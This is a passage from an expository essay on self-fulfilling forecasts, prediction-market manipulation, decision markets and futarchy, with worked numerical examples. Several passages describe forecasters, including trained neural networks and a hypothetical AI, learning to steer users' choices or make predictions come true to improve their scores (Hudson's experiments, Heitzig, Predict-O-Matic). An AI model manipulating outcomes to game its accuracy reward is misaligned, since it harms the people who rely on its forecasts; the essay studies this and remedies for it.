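Her best report is therefore 0.4. When the festival scores the two experts separately, they both report 0.3. Paying each expert relative to the other removes the temptation to make the event more predictable, because unpredictability lowers both scores equally. The payments always sum to zero, so the experts can't gain by colluding.

Subtracting another trader's score makes 0.4 the best report here. Treutlein and Hudson remark that the subtraction makes no difference to their market game, which would be true if no trader could affect the chance.

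Under relative pay, an expert can still gain by leaving the self-consistent forecast if her report moves the chance more than halfway from her rival's forecast to her own, because her forecast is then the closer of the two. For two equal experts and a linear response, this happens when the slope of f is above 1.

Hudson studies forecasters whose predictions guide a choice between actions, and shows that scoring them relative to one another gives them no reason to steer that choice. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this, and concludes that such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

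In an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained small neural networks so that they could benefit from influencing the user's choice of action. Networks scored only on their own accuracy got better at predicting the results of the chosen action but worse at predicting results across all actions, and the user's results stopped improving early. Networks trained on relative accuracy avoided both problems. Relative training also removed manipulation that a network had already learned. The version that compared two slightly different predictions removed it faster than training in which manipulation no longer benefited the network.

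The proofs assume that all forecasters know the true chances. Without that assumption, a forecaster can gain by steering towards events that her rival understands poorly. Suppose both know that one event has a 50 percent chance. She also knows that a second event has a 90 percent chance, but her rival puts it at 60 percent. Her average lead is zero on the first event and 0.09 on the second, so she wants the user to make the choice that leads to the second. Hudson's experiments with differing predictions are encouraging, but both predictions came from the same network, so neither forecaster had much private knowledge.

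### Conditional forecasts and repeated outcomes

Boeken and colleagues propose making a separate forecast for each possible response. The festival would therefore forecast sales for each level of public excitement. It would also need to be sure that its forecast affected sales only through excitement and that no hidden cause affected both excitement and sales. Boeken and colleagues prove that nothing weaker guarantees that a correct forecast exists if one knows only which factors affect which.

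Even then, ordinary scoring rules can fail. In one example, traffic is hard to predict on Route A and easy to predict on Route B. A forecaster can announce a terrible jam on Route A, so that everybody takes Route B, and earn a good score by forecasting Route B accurately. Nobody finds out what traffic on Route A would have been. Boeken and colleagues prove that, under broad conditions, no ordinary scoring rule that rewards predictable outcomes ensures that the forecast is correct even for the response that actually occurs.

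A user can pay for correct forecasts in two ways. If the user always takes the action that looks best in the forecasts, one way is to give the forecaster a share in the result plus a small bonus for accuracy. Suppose one treatment succeeds 60 percent of the time and another 50 percent, and the forecaster receives $1 for a success and up to 9 cents for accuracy. Steering the user to the worse treatment would cost the forecaster 10 cents on average and could add at most 9 cents to the accuracy bonus. The user has to know a lower limit on the difference between the treatments' success rates to set the bonus.

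The other method estimates how unpredictable the outcome was and removes that part of the penalty. With squared error, it needs at least two outcomes under each response that occurs. For two outcomes, y₁ and y₂, the corrected penalty is

(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p).

If the outcomes are independent and each has chance q, the average penalty is (q − p)², which no longer includes the unpredictability term q(1 − q).

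This method also works for unconditional forecasts, as long as a correct one exists. Suppose the expert publishes a single forecast for two similar festivals that sell out independently. If she reports 0, each festival has a 0.2 chance of selling out. She pays $1 only if both sell out, so her average penalty is 4 cents. If she reports 0.4, her average penalty is zero.

The correction can't be used for a one-time event, such as the failure of a particular bank. It also requires the outcomes to be independent. If a high forecast made the two festivals more likely to succeed or fail together, the expert would again have a reason to distort it. When several forecasts are self-consistent, each has an average penalty of zero, so the expert has to pick one without a financial reason to prefer it.

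### Choosing among accurate forecasts

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, regards this remaining choice as the main danger, since a capable AI forecaster could use it to bring about outcomes it prefers. One proposed solution is to ask the forecaster what would happen if nobody saw the answer. Heitzig objects that the answer would then describe a situation that won't occur, because somebody will see it. If the festival had a 0.3 chance of selling out without any forecast, publishing 0.3 would raise the chance to 0.35.

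Heitzig instead proposes reporting a set of probabilities chosen by a fixed rule. In the paper's example, a start-up's chance of success has self-consistent values of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and would be 0.4 if the forecaster refused to answer. The rule selects the smallest set that satisfies two conditions. First, if readers narrow the set down in any way and act on the narrower set, the true chance is still in the original set. Second, every value in the original set is the true chance under some such narrowing.

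Suppose the forecaster can answer with an interval, the chance of the event rises continuously with the forecast, and announcing an interval never produces a chance that no single value in it would produce. The interval then runs from the chance when no forecast is announced to the value that repeated correction would reach from there. In the example, it runs from 0.1 to 0.4. A variant that must include every self-consistent value gives 0.1 to 0.9.

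The rule moves the choice from the forecaster to whoever selects the rule, and the two intervals give a founder very different impressions. An interval from 0.1 to 0.9 is also little help in deciding whether to invest. To calculate either interval, one must estimate how people would react to many reports that the forecaster never publishes, and Heitzig leaves open how to obtain these estimates.

### Accurate forecasts that do harm

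A forecast can still harm the people it affects even if it is honest or follows a fixed rule. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from cancer care. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients near the end of life, so it reserves the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects but benefit more from radiotherapy, so the policy withholds treatment from the people it would help most.

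Suppose that 50 percent of patients with fast-growing tumours survive for six months with treatment, and 30 percent do without it. A model trained when the hospital treated everyone forecasts 50 percent. If the hospital now treats only patients with a forecast above 60 percent, it stops treating this group, and 30 percent survive. After retraining, the model forecasts 30 percent. That forecast is self-consistent and will pass every accuracy check, but 20 more patients in every hundred die within six months than when the hospital treated everyone.

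Even before retraining, the model would score better on a common test than it did at first. Hospitals often check how well a model separates patients who survive from those who don't, and withholding treatment from the group with worse prospects widens the gap in survival between the groups. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting where doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. They also prove that if a model's probabilities are accurate both before and after the hospital starts using it, the model hasn't changed any group's outcomes and so was useless for deciding on treatment.

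A drop in a model's accuracy can be a sign of success. If a model forecasts a high risk of heart attack for some patients, and doctors give them preventive drugs that work, fewer of them will have heart attacks than the model predicted. Retraining the model to restore its accuracy would lower the forecast risk for such patients, and doctors who relied on the new forecasts might stop prescribing the drugs.

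## A trader who can move what settles the bet

The festival's expert could influence ticket sales only by publishing a number that people reacted to. Some traders have more direct ways to make a bet pay. If a contract settles on a price, a trader can push that price, and if it settles on what somebody does, that person can bet on their own action.

### Pushing one price to win a bet on another

Suppose contract B pays $1 if a bill passes, and the bill's true chance is 0.3. Contract A pays $1 if B's price closes at or above 0.5. People trade B with a logarithmic market maker, a program that always has shares to sell and raises the price a little with each sale. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, give the formulas. When traders hold y shares in "yes" and n shares in "no", the price of "yes" is

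e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

and a purchase costs whatever it adds to b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)). The number b is the market's liquidity. The larger it is, the more money it takes to move the price.

With b = 100, a trader must buy about 85 shares for $33.65 to move B's price from 0.3 to 0.5. If B's true chance is 0.3, those shares are worth $25.42 on average, so she loses about $8. But if she has already bought 1,000 shares of A at 0.3, she gains $700 on them because each now pays $1. If B's price and true chance were both 0.49 to begin with, moving the price to 0.5 would lose her only 2 cents on average, because the loss from a small push grows with the square of the price change.

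Other traders can profit by undoing the push. Someone who sells 85 shares at the inflated prices brings B back to 0.3 and expects to earn the $8 she loses. She can push again, but after about 85 rounds her losses on B would use up the $700. This only works if the other traders have time to respond, and they won't if she waits until a second before the close.

Standing offers don't have this problem. If other traders have offered 4,700 shares at 0.45, she must buy them all to get past that price, at an average loss of 15 cents each, or $705 in total, and the push is no longer profitable. But the sellers would need about $2,600 to cover their offers and would earn nothing on days when nobody pushed. A sponsor could instead deepen the market by raising b to 8,500, where the push costs as much as it gains, but a market maker that opens at 0.5 with that much liquidity can lose up to $5,900.

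Limiting each trader's stake is another defence, but it works only if the cap on A is small compared with the cost of moving B. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) gives the example of PredictIt, which capped traders at $3,500 per market in 2025. That cap would be too high here, since $3,500 buys more than 11,000 shares of A at 0.3, and twelve are enough to make the push worthwhile.

Whoever sold her the A shares loses $700 and has just as much reason to push B down. If the sellers expect her to push B up, they will ask nearly $1 for A, and her profit disappears. A's price then depends on who holds A and how deep the market in B is, and hardly at all on the bill.

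### Contracts that settle on their own last price

Some questions have no answer that anyone can check, such as whether a policy caused a fall in crime. A market on such a question could pay out its own closing price, but then f(p) = p for every p, so every price is self-consistent. With b = 100, a trader who moves the price from 0.3 to 0.9 just before the close pays $195 for 304 shares and receives 90 cents for each, a gain of $79. Pushing the price further up gains more, and pushing it down can also be profitable. Someone who knows the true answer has no reason to push the price back, because the payout doesn't depend on that answer.

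Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, still settle on a late report but make it hard to control. Participants arrive one at a time, each with some private information. They see all earlier reports and make one of their own. After each report the market stops with probability α. The last k participants receive a flat fee. Everyone else receives

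r × ln(q/q′) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − q′)),

where q is their report, q′ is the report just before it, and r is the final report. Suppose the previous report was 0.5 and the final one is 0.8. A report of 0.7 then earns 0.17, while an overconfident 0.95 earns only 0.05. For a fixed r, the best report is r itself, so participants try to predict the final report.

That doesn't yet give participants a reason to be honest. Later participants learn from earlier reports, and two confident reports that agree pay more than two uncertain ones, so a participant might exaggerate to make the final reporter more confident. If the final reporter couldn't see the earlier reports, participants would instead be tempted to shade theirs towards what everybody believed at the start.

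Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by placing at least k people with information of their own between a scored participant and the end of the market. The most that an exaggeration can shift the final report shrinks exponentially as k grows. If each participant has one clue that is right two thirds of the time, their formula gives k = 6. With α = 1/56, the market would then average 50 scored reports and six that earn a flat fee. Each participant would have a 90 percent chance of being scored, and nobody knows in advance who will report last, so even the final reporter has a reason to be honest.

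They prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, and a strict one, so anyone who deviates alone expects to lose. The proof has five assumptions:

- Everyone is rational and risk-neutral, and everyone knows this.
- Everyone starts from the same probabilities and knows that the others do.
- Different clues always lead to different estimates.
- The clues are independent of one another once the true answer is fixed.
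- No clue is arbitrarily weak or arbitrarily strong.

Only the last assumption goes beyond what theorists usually assume about ordinary prediction markets. The second looks the most doubtful in practice. Brown and McCormick considered the mechanism for a platform where people bet on arguments, and they conclude that honesty depends on this second assumption. The mechanism also has other equilibria, including one where everybody repeats the same number and earns nothing, and another where everybody swaps "yes" and "no".

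The theorem also assumes that participants care only about their payments from the market, so it does not cover our trader with 1,000 shares of A. Random stopping still makes manipulation harder for her, because she can't wait until the last second and honest participants who report after her will dilute her influence. But if one report in ten is hers, she has a one in ten chance of making the final one. Srinivasan and colleagues report no trial with real participants and call such tests the most important next step.

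### Five-minute Bitcoin contracts

In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract much like A. Every five minutes, people could bet on whether Bitcoin would end the next five minutes at or above its starting price. The contract settled on a single reading of an average price across many exchanges. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) models such contracts and then looks for manipulation in the trading records.

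In their model, an asset is worth either σ more or σ less than expected, with equal chances. A manipulator, who doesn't know which, may buy the contract. One order for the asset then arrives, and a last order follows just before the close. If the manipulator holds the contract, she can place that last order. The contract pays $1 if the market's final estimate of the asset's value, plus a little random noise, is above zero. The noise makes the expected payoff rise gradually as the estimate crosses zero. Without it, the payoff would jump at zero and the model might have no equilibrium. Logical induction requires continuity for the same reason.

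Suppose σ is $1 and 40 percent of ordinary orders come from someone who knows the value. After a sale, the market's estimate is 40 cents below zero and the contract is about to expire worthless. If nobody suspects manipulation, one more purchase of the asset brings the estimate back to zero, where the contract pays 50 cents on average. The manipulator overpays for the asset by 40 cents, so she gains 10 cents overall. But if the asset's market makers believe she made one in a hundred of the contract purchases, they raise the price less after a late purchase of the asset. With noise of up to 10 cents either way, her gain falls to about 6 cents. She therefore does best by manipulating only some of the time.

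Market makers can't tell the manipulator's orders from informed ones, so informed late purchases also move the price less and the closing price contains less information. Ordinary buyers of the contract lose too, because after anyone buys it, market makers discount late purchases of the asset, which makes the closing price less favorable to the buyer. The manipulator can offset this effect with her own order, but ordinary buyers can't. The prediction market's market maker gains from it.

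The records fit this account. After the launch, the imbalance between purchases and sales on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, rose by about 50 percent in the last ten seconds before each close. The rise was 3.9 times as large when the contract was still close to even, which is when a push is most likely to decide the outcome. In those cases about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, which should not happen when real news moves the price.

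Dai and colleagues then classify the tenth of five-minute periods with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600, as manipulated. In those periods, a side with at least a 90 percent chance just before the close lost 34 percent of the time when the late orders went against it, compared with 1 percent in normal periods. This is weaker evidence of intent than it looks, because a large late order can overturn a bet whatever the reason for it. But they argue that the reason can't be hedging, because a contract that is almost certain to pay barely responds to Bitcoin's price, so its seller has almost nothing to hedge.

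They identify 821 accounts, out of about 243,000, as probable manipulators. These accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods and broke even in the rest, while retail traders lost $7.6 million. But they selected the accounts for having made money in those periods, so some may just have been lucky.

The best evidence comes from a rule change on August 14, 2026, when Polymarket began settling the contract on the average price over the final 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as far. The unusual late trading largely disappeared, and the late pushes that remained no longer overturned bets more often than usual. Over 79 days before the change, 921 accounts that met the same test made $7.4 million in manipulated periods. In the 79 days after it, they made $8,000. Accounts that had merely been lucky would also have earned less after the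 change, but luck can't explain why most of the unusual late trading disappeared. A longer contract also seems to help. Late trading rose only about 7 percent at the closes of Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, with no reversal.

### Experiments with manipulators

Earlier research was more reassuring. In a theoretical model by Hanson and Oprea (2009), a manipulator can even make prices more accurate, because the chance to profit by trading against the manipulator gives others a reason to become informed. A laboratory study by Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) also found manipulation ineffective. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes the design of that study, in which an asset would pay one of three amounts. Half the traders knew one amount it would not pay and the other half knew the other, so together they had enough information to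 work out the correct amount. Some traders also received a bonus that rose with the median price, but the others knew these traders would try to push the price up and allowed for it.

In a 2007 experiment, manipulators earned a bonus for misleading people watching the market, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate. Manipulators in both experiments still bore their own trading losses. Deck and colleagues removed that restraint by paying a manipulator only according to how much a group of forecasters, who watched the prices, bet on the wrong outcome. Eight traders each received a clue that was right two thirds of the time, and traded a share worth either 0 or 100. The manipulator knew the true value and had four times as much cash as any of them, a third of all the money in the market.

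| Session | Correlation between average price and the best estimate from all clues |
|---|---|
| No manipulators | 0.69 |
| No manipulators, more cash | 0.59 |
| Manipulator active in 16 of 20 rounds | 0.02 |

The prices had lost almost all their information, although the unfilled offers to buy and sell still contained some. Each row comes from a single session with one group of traders, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Deck and colleagues designed the experiment to favour the manipulator, but a trader with a large enough bet elsewhere is in much the same position, because her losses in the market she is manipulating matter little to her.

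In real markets on longer questions, prices recover slowly from manipulation. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, randomly divided 817 Manifold markets into three groups. They placed bets that raised the price by five percentage points in one group and lowered it by five in another, and left the third alone. Prices moved back fairly quickly in the first week and more slowly after that, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. It faded more in markets with more traders and in those whose question also ran on another platform. A follow-up in a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results.

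Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that small pushes to the price last because the resulting prices still look plausible, and traders may take them as information. *Binary Option Market Manipulation by Influencing Belief Dynamics* (Waldhausen and Griffin, 2025) models the extreme case, in which traders' beliefs move towards the price, the price moves towards their beliefs, and the market can come to rest at any price everyone agrees on. A powerful trader can then pull other traders' beliefs along with the price. Outside evidence limits this drift, which would explain why markets were harder to move when the same question was also traded on another platform.

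### Acting on the event

Changing the event that settles a bet is sometimes easier than moving the market price. On October 30, 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, ended the company's quarterly earnings call by listing "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) reports that users of Kalshi and Polymarket had bet $84,000 on which words people would say during the call. Armstrong settled some of those bets in a few seconds at no cost. The report doesn't mention any bet by Armstrong himself, but the episode shows how easily someone could manipulate such a market.

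Averaging, deeper markets and standing offers don't protect against this, because they make it more expensive to move a price, and Armstrong didn't have to move one. People who trade against such a person are betting on what the person will do, not correcting a mistake.

The writer with the unfinished draft has the same power. Suppose she can trade 100 shares at the self-consistent price of 0.5625. If she buys them and finishes, she gains about $44. If she sells them and doesn't finish, she gains about $56. At any price above 0.5, she makes more by selling and not finishing than by buying and finishing. Her chance of finishing now depends on her holdings as well as the price, but the response function f(p) depends only on the price. Other traders would need to know her holdings to work out the right price.

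### Steering inside a logical inductor

The trick with A and B can't work forever in a logical inductor. Suppose there is a new claim Bn each day, and 30 percent of these claims are true, with no pattern a fast program could detect. Let An be the claim that Bn's price on day n is at least 0.5. This is a statement about a program's output, so traders can buy An in advance. To keep winning, a manipulator would have to keep the price of Bn at 0.5 or more day after day. The average price would then stay at least 0.2 above the fraction of true claims, which Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem on unbiasedness rules out. In their construction, the manipulator would lose an average of at least 20 cents on each share of Bn, and cheap An shares would run out as their sellers lost money. The theorem does allow a manipulator to push up the price of Bn on any finite number of days.

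The theorems on accuracy and exploitation can't rule out a trader steering a claim that comes true if its price is high. A trader who drives the price to 1 makes that price accurate and loses nothing. The trader might need to spend more at first, for example by betting against others who hold the price near zero, but each successful push also takes money from those opponents.

Budgets limit how hard a trader can push the price. Until the deductive process proves the claim, the budgeter allows for the possibility that the shares are worthless, so a trader with a $5 budget who buys 0.6 shares a day at $1 can buy for eight days before having to wait for a proof. The trading firm's weights limit later traders even more. All the copies of the tenth trader on its list, with every possible budget, can together lose only about a fifth of a cent. Unless they have already made money, they can tip a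 price only when the other orders leave it close to balance.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no efficient trader can make unlimited gains at limited risk, and their construction caps each trader's gains. These results limit how much money a trader can make by steering prices, but not how often this happens or what it is worth to somebody outside the market. The earlier example of a market maker that posts 1 forever for self-fulfilling claims implies that a logical inductor can do the same. Whether traders in the actual algorithm would steer its prices is debatable, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists them.

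The traders in this model are also fixed rules with no interests outside the market. They would steer the outcome only if somebody wrote a rule to do so or if the market happened to reward rules that have this effect.

### The Predict-O-Matic

Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* explores the second possibility in an informal story about a forecasting system. The system's builders want only accurate forecasts, but bettors inside it can learn to profit by making their forecasts come true. A later post, *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, lists two of the story's concerns: forecasts may become self-fulfilling prophecies, and the system may push the world towards whatever is easy to predict.

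A small model shows how the first could happen without any bettor planning it. Suppose the public forecast is the average of many bettors' forecasts, weighted by wealth, and a bank fails if the forecast of its failure is above 0.5. Each bettor divides all their wealth between "yes" and "no" in proportion to their forecast. One bettor has 4 percent of the wealth, and everyone else forecasts 0.48. If this bettor forecasts 1, the average rises to 0.5008 and the bank fails. The bettor put all their money on "yes" at about 50 cents, so it doubles, to 8 percent of the total.

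Next time, the bettor can tip the forecast even if the others are at 0.46. If it copies the others' forecast whenever it can't tip the outcome, it loses nothing between successes. After four narrow successes, it has more than half the wealth and can decide the outcome alone. A predictor that contains many rules and gives more weight to the successful ones will favour a rule like this if it contains one, even if nobody designed the rule to cause bank failures.

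The same process also rewards the opposite rule. When the others forecast 0.48, a bettor with 4 percent of the wealth who forecasts 0 keeps the bank safe and makes a profit of 85 percent. If both bettors take part with equal wealth, the forecast stays below 0.5, the bank survives, and the one who bet on failure loses everything. Which rule wins depends on initial wealth and the other bettors' forecasts, not on the public's interest in the bank.

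A bettor that could cause the failure without relying on the forecast would be more dangerous. If it bet on the failure at a price of 0.05 and then caused it, its money would grow almost twentyfold, so it would gain most from events that everyone else thought unlikely.

Demski's story is an argument about what could happen, not evidence that trained predictors contain such bettors. Whether it happens depends on how the system learns, as with the festival forecasts. A market that shifts wealth to winning bettors rewards them even when they caused the outcome they bet on.

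Competition for wealth weakens the story's other concern, because a bettor who makes the world more predictable for everyone gains no advantage over the others. Hudson's forecasters similarly lost their reason to steer the outcome when their reward depended on beating each other. But a bettor can still profit from a self-fulfilling forecast by winning money from rivals who expected something else.

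## A market whose prices choose the action

Traders have the most direct influence on events when somebody promises to act on their prices. Suppose a charity can afford one of two projects, A or B, and wants the one more likely to meet its target. It opens a market on each project's success and funds the one with the higher price. The economist Robin Hanson proposed such decision markets in 1999. He calls their use in government futarchy, where voters decide what counts as success and markets are used to decide which policies will achieve it.

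Since the charity funds only one project, nobody will find out how the other would have done. Hanson's contracts handle this with a refund. If the charity funds A, a share in A's success pays $1 if A succeeds and nothing if A fails. If the charity doesn't fund A, buyers get their money back.

Hanson's *Conditional Markets* builds such a contract from ordinary shares, with the example of whether moving troops would lead to war. Suppose a share that pays $1 if the troops move costs 30 cents, and one that pays $1 if they move and war follows costs 6 cents. The implied chance of war if the troops move is 6/30, or 20 percent. A trader who swaps a fifth of a share of the first kind for one share of the second is betting that war will follow if the troops move. If the troops don't move, both kinds of share become worthless, so the trader loses nothing by swapping.

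One can sometimes estimate conditional prices from ordinary ones. *From prediction markets to decision markets and beyond* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) compares changes in the Democrats' chance of winning an election with changes in the chance that their candidate, Platner, would drop out. It concludes that Platner was lowering the party's chance by about ten percentage points compared with an unknown replacement. For example, if news raises the chance of a withdrawal by 30 points and the party's chance by 3, the implied difference between the party's chances with and without him is 3/30, or ten points. The method assumes that the news affects the party's chance only through the withdrawal, so the post recommends trading the conditional contracts directly.

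The refund allows many consistent prices. Suppose A would succeed 80 percent of the time and B 90 percent, but A costs 80 cents and B costs 30. The charity funds A, A's price is accurate, and everyone who bet on B gets a refund. B's price could be anything below 80 cents, and a small trader would gain nothing by correcting it. A trader with enough money to lift B above 80 cents could profit, because the charity would then fund B and the bet would count. The charity would also benefit in this case, but a trader could use the same power to harm it.

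### Getting the worse project funded

Suppose instead that project A's price is 0.80, which is correct, and project B's is 0.30, but an expert knows that B's chance of success is 0.75. The charity pays by the logarithmic rule. Someone who moves a project's price from p to r receives ln(r/p) if the project succeeds and ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it fails, but only if the charity funds that project.

If the expert honestly moves B to 0.75, the charity still funds A and she earns nothing. If she moves B to 0.81, the charity funds B, and her expected score is

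0.75 × ln(0.81/0.30) + 0.25 × ln(0.19/0.70) ≈ 0.42.

She loses very little by exaggerating, since an honest report would have earned her only 0.43 even if the charity had funded B. The charity funds a project that is five percentage points less likely to succeed.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first formalized this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). They proved that if the decision maker takes the option with the best forecast, no ordinary scoring rule makes honest reporting optimal for every trader. If there is only one expert, a suitable rule can at least get her to name the best option.

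The expert can also profit by lowering the forecast for the better option. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager choosing between two developers. The market gives the first a 60 percent chance of finishing on time and the second 80 percent. An expert who thinks the right figures are 70 and 80 can earn money only by correcting the first, so she pretends that the second is incompetent to get the manager to hire the first. She loses no money by lying, because nobody scores forecasts about a developer who wasn't hired. The charity's expert could likewise earn the full 0.43 by moving B to its true value of 0.75 and A down to 0.74.

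Another trader could then earn about 0.01 by moving A back to 0.80, since the charity would fund A again. The expert therefore does best to trade last. Her expected score depends on later reports because they help determine which project the charity funds, whereas in an ordinary prediction market it is settled once she reports.

### Funding every project with some probability

In Chen and colleagues' solution, the charity chooses a project at random, giving every project some chance, and divides each payment by the chance that the funded project had of being chosen. For example, the project with the higher price might get a 95 percent chance and the other 5 percent.

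| Expert's report on B | Chance that the charity funds B | Payment multiplied by | Average score if it funds B | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (honest) | 5% | 20 | 0.430 | 0.430 |
| 0.81 | 95% | 1.05 | 0.419 | 0.419 |

The chance of funding a project and the multiplier always cancel, so the expert's expected payment is the same as if the charity funded both projects and ran an ordinary prediction market on each. She can still influence the decision, but she can't raise her expected payment by doing so.

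Chen and colleagues also prove that no payment rule can make honest reporting uniquely best unless every option has some chance of being chosen. Suppose the charity will certainly not fund B, and two experts disagree only about B. Any given report then has the same expected payment for both experts, so the rule can't make each expert's own belief the uniquely best report.

Randomizing has drawbacks. Funding B 5 percent of the time lowers the average chance of success by only a quarter of a percentage point here, but doing so would be much worse if B were dangerous. The payments also vary a lot. An honest expert who moves B's price from 0.30 to 0.75 usually gets nothing. If the charity does fund B, she receives 18.3 units if it succeeds and owes 20.6 if it fails. The proof assumes that she cares only about her average payment.

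The charity can reduce the chance of taking the worse option only by risking larger payments. Suppose both markets open at 0.50 and close at 0.80 for A and 0.75 for B, and the charity pays $100 per unit of score. Before any multiplier, it could owe at most $41 on B. With a budget of $1,000, it must give B at least a 4.1 percent chance of being chosen, and with $10,000 that minimum falls to 0.41 percent. If an option's chance can get arbitrarily close to zero, the possible loss has no limit.

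The charity also has to keep its promise to fund whichever option the draw selects. If it selects B, the staff will see that A has the better forecast and be tempted to fund A anyway. If traders expect that, B has no real chance of funding and the original problem returns. Chen and colleagues think decision markets will probably need a more credible design before anyone can use them in practice.

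They also wanted a version in which people trade shares instead of reporting probabilities. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) provides one with the same expected payments, though the actual payments may be distributed differently.

Even a charity that keeps its promise is protected only against traders who don't care which project it funds. At $100 per unit, moving B's price from 0.75 to 0.81 costs a trader about $1.09 on average. The move also raises B's chance of being funded from 5 to 95 percent, which is worth $900 to a supplier who would earn $1,000 from the project.

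### What a conditional price measures

A decision market can also choose badly when nobody is trying to manipulate it. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, argues that these prices estimate which outcomes accompany a decision, but a decision maker usually needs to know which outcomes the decision would cause. The blogger Dynomight made the argument at length in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* in June 2025, and Hanson replied.

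Dynomight starts from the refund. If a share in A's success costs x, a buyer's expected gain is the chance that the charity funds A, multiplied by A's chance of success *given that the charity funds it* minus x. The price should therefore approach that conditional chance, which neither side disputes.

The argument also works only if the conditional chance differs from the chance that A would succeed if someone simply decided to fund it. Dynomight illustrates this difference with vitamin D. People with high levels are about 56 percent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be thinner and richer, and randomized trials suggest that the vitamin itself does little. A market on deaths among people with high levels would reflect their weight and wealth as well as any effect of the vitamin.

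The same thing can happen with a company's decision. Suppose there are two equally likely cases. In the first, a firm's shares would be worth $100 if the board dismissed the chief executive and $80 if it didn't. In the second, they would be worth $130 and $140. The board knows which case is real, but traders don't. It dismisses the chief executive only in the first case, so the conditional prices are $100 for dismissal and $140 for keeping the chief executive. Given what the traders know, dismissal is slightly better, with an average of $115 against $110, but an outsider comparing the conditional prices would conclude that it is much worse.

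*Decision Selection Bias*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, gives a similar example and describes such reversals as rare. In Hanson's view, conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the prices don't reflect. The remedy is to let the market make the decision, or to let the decision-makers trade in it.

Dynomight replies that the problem remains even if the market decides, because a closing price carries information. Suppose a bent coin is equally likely to have a 20 or 60 percent chance of landing heads, so your estimate is 40 percent. A referee will flip it only if shares in "heads" close above 50 cents, and otherwise everyone gets a refund. Other traders are studying the coin, and the price closes above 50 cents nine times in ten if the chance of heads is 60 percent and one time in ten if it is 20 percent. If the referee flips the coin,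 the chance of heads is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 56 percent. It therefore makes sense to pay up to 56 cents for a share, although your estimate for the coin is only 40 percent.

In the comments, Nate Soares objects that this works only while somebody else is doing the research. A trader who raises the price from 49 to 51 cents without studying the coin causes the flip but learns nothing about the coin by doing so, so the share is still worth 40 cents to them. His example is amputating a cancer patient's left leg, which would be the best treatment only if some unlikely test results came back. Traders might overpay for shares in it as long as it looked unlikely to win, but they would sell if it were about to win without those results. On this view, the prices of the losing options can't be trusted, but the winner may still be the right choice. Dynomight agrees that a trader who knows they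 are the last to bid should bid honestly, but worries that everyone would then wait until the last second.

### Two coins

A stronger example shows that the ranking can be wrong too. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59 percent chance of always landing heads and a 41 percent chance of always landing tails. The referee flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds bets on the other. Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, ran this market with a rule that, 24 hours before the close, traders would learn which kind of coin B was. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that B's price rose to about 90 cents.

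That price was reasonable because traders expected bets on B to count mainly if B always landed heads. The price corresponds to the market picking the wrong coin about one time in seven. It also did no harm, because traders would know the truth before the referee chose.

Dynomight then changed the timing. Every day, a random number from 1 to 30 determines what happens. A 1 closes the market at once, a 2 reveals which kind of coin B is, and any other number does nothing. The close and the revelation are equally likely to come first. Suppose B has the higher price before the revelation. Half the time, the referee flips B without knowing what it is. The other half, the referee flips it only if it always lands heads. The chance of heads given that the referee flips B is therefore

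0.59/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) ≈ 0.74.

B should cost 74 cents, and the referee will flip it if the market closes early, even though A is the better coin. A is only one percentage point better here, but the gap could be much larger. By the same formula, a trick coin with a 43 percent chance of always landing heads would cost just over 60 cents, which is still more than A.

Soares's objection doesn't help in this case. If A had the higher price before the revelation, bets on B would count only when traders had learned that B always lands heads. A share in B would then be worth $1, and traders would buy it until its price rose above A's. So the only consistent prices are ones where B, the worse coin, has the higher price.

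In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that both versions produce badly biased prices. He attributes this to information that arrives after traders set a price but before someone decides. He would avoid the bias by announcing the decision shortly before making it and letting insiders trade first. If nobody knows when the decision will come, a new market can open just before each possible decision time, with the options A, B, and wait. A bet on B would then count only if the referee flipped B immediately, so B would cost 59 cents and lose to A.

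This answers the coin examples, but it requires control over the timing. A company board can announce that it will decide at noon on Friday, but a president considering military action may decide at any time, on the basis of secret intelligence. Dynomight's general claim is correct, and Hanson doesn't defend the opposite claim in his comments under the post. He asks only that the bets and the decision use the same kind of probability, and takes no position on which kind that should be. Good timing can remove the problem, so "fundamental" is too strong a word for it, but it is more than "minor" for many of the political decisions that futarchy is meant to improve.

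### Randomized and indirect remedies

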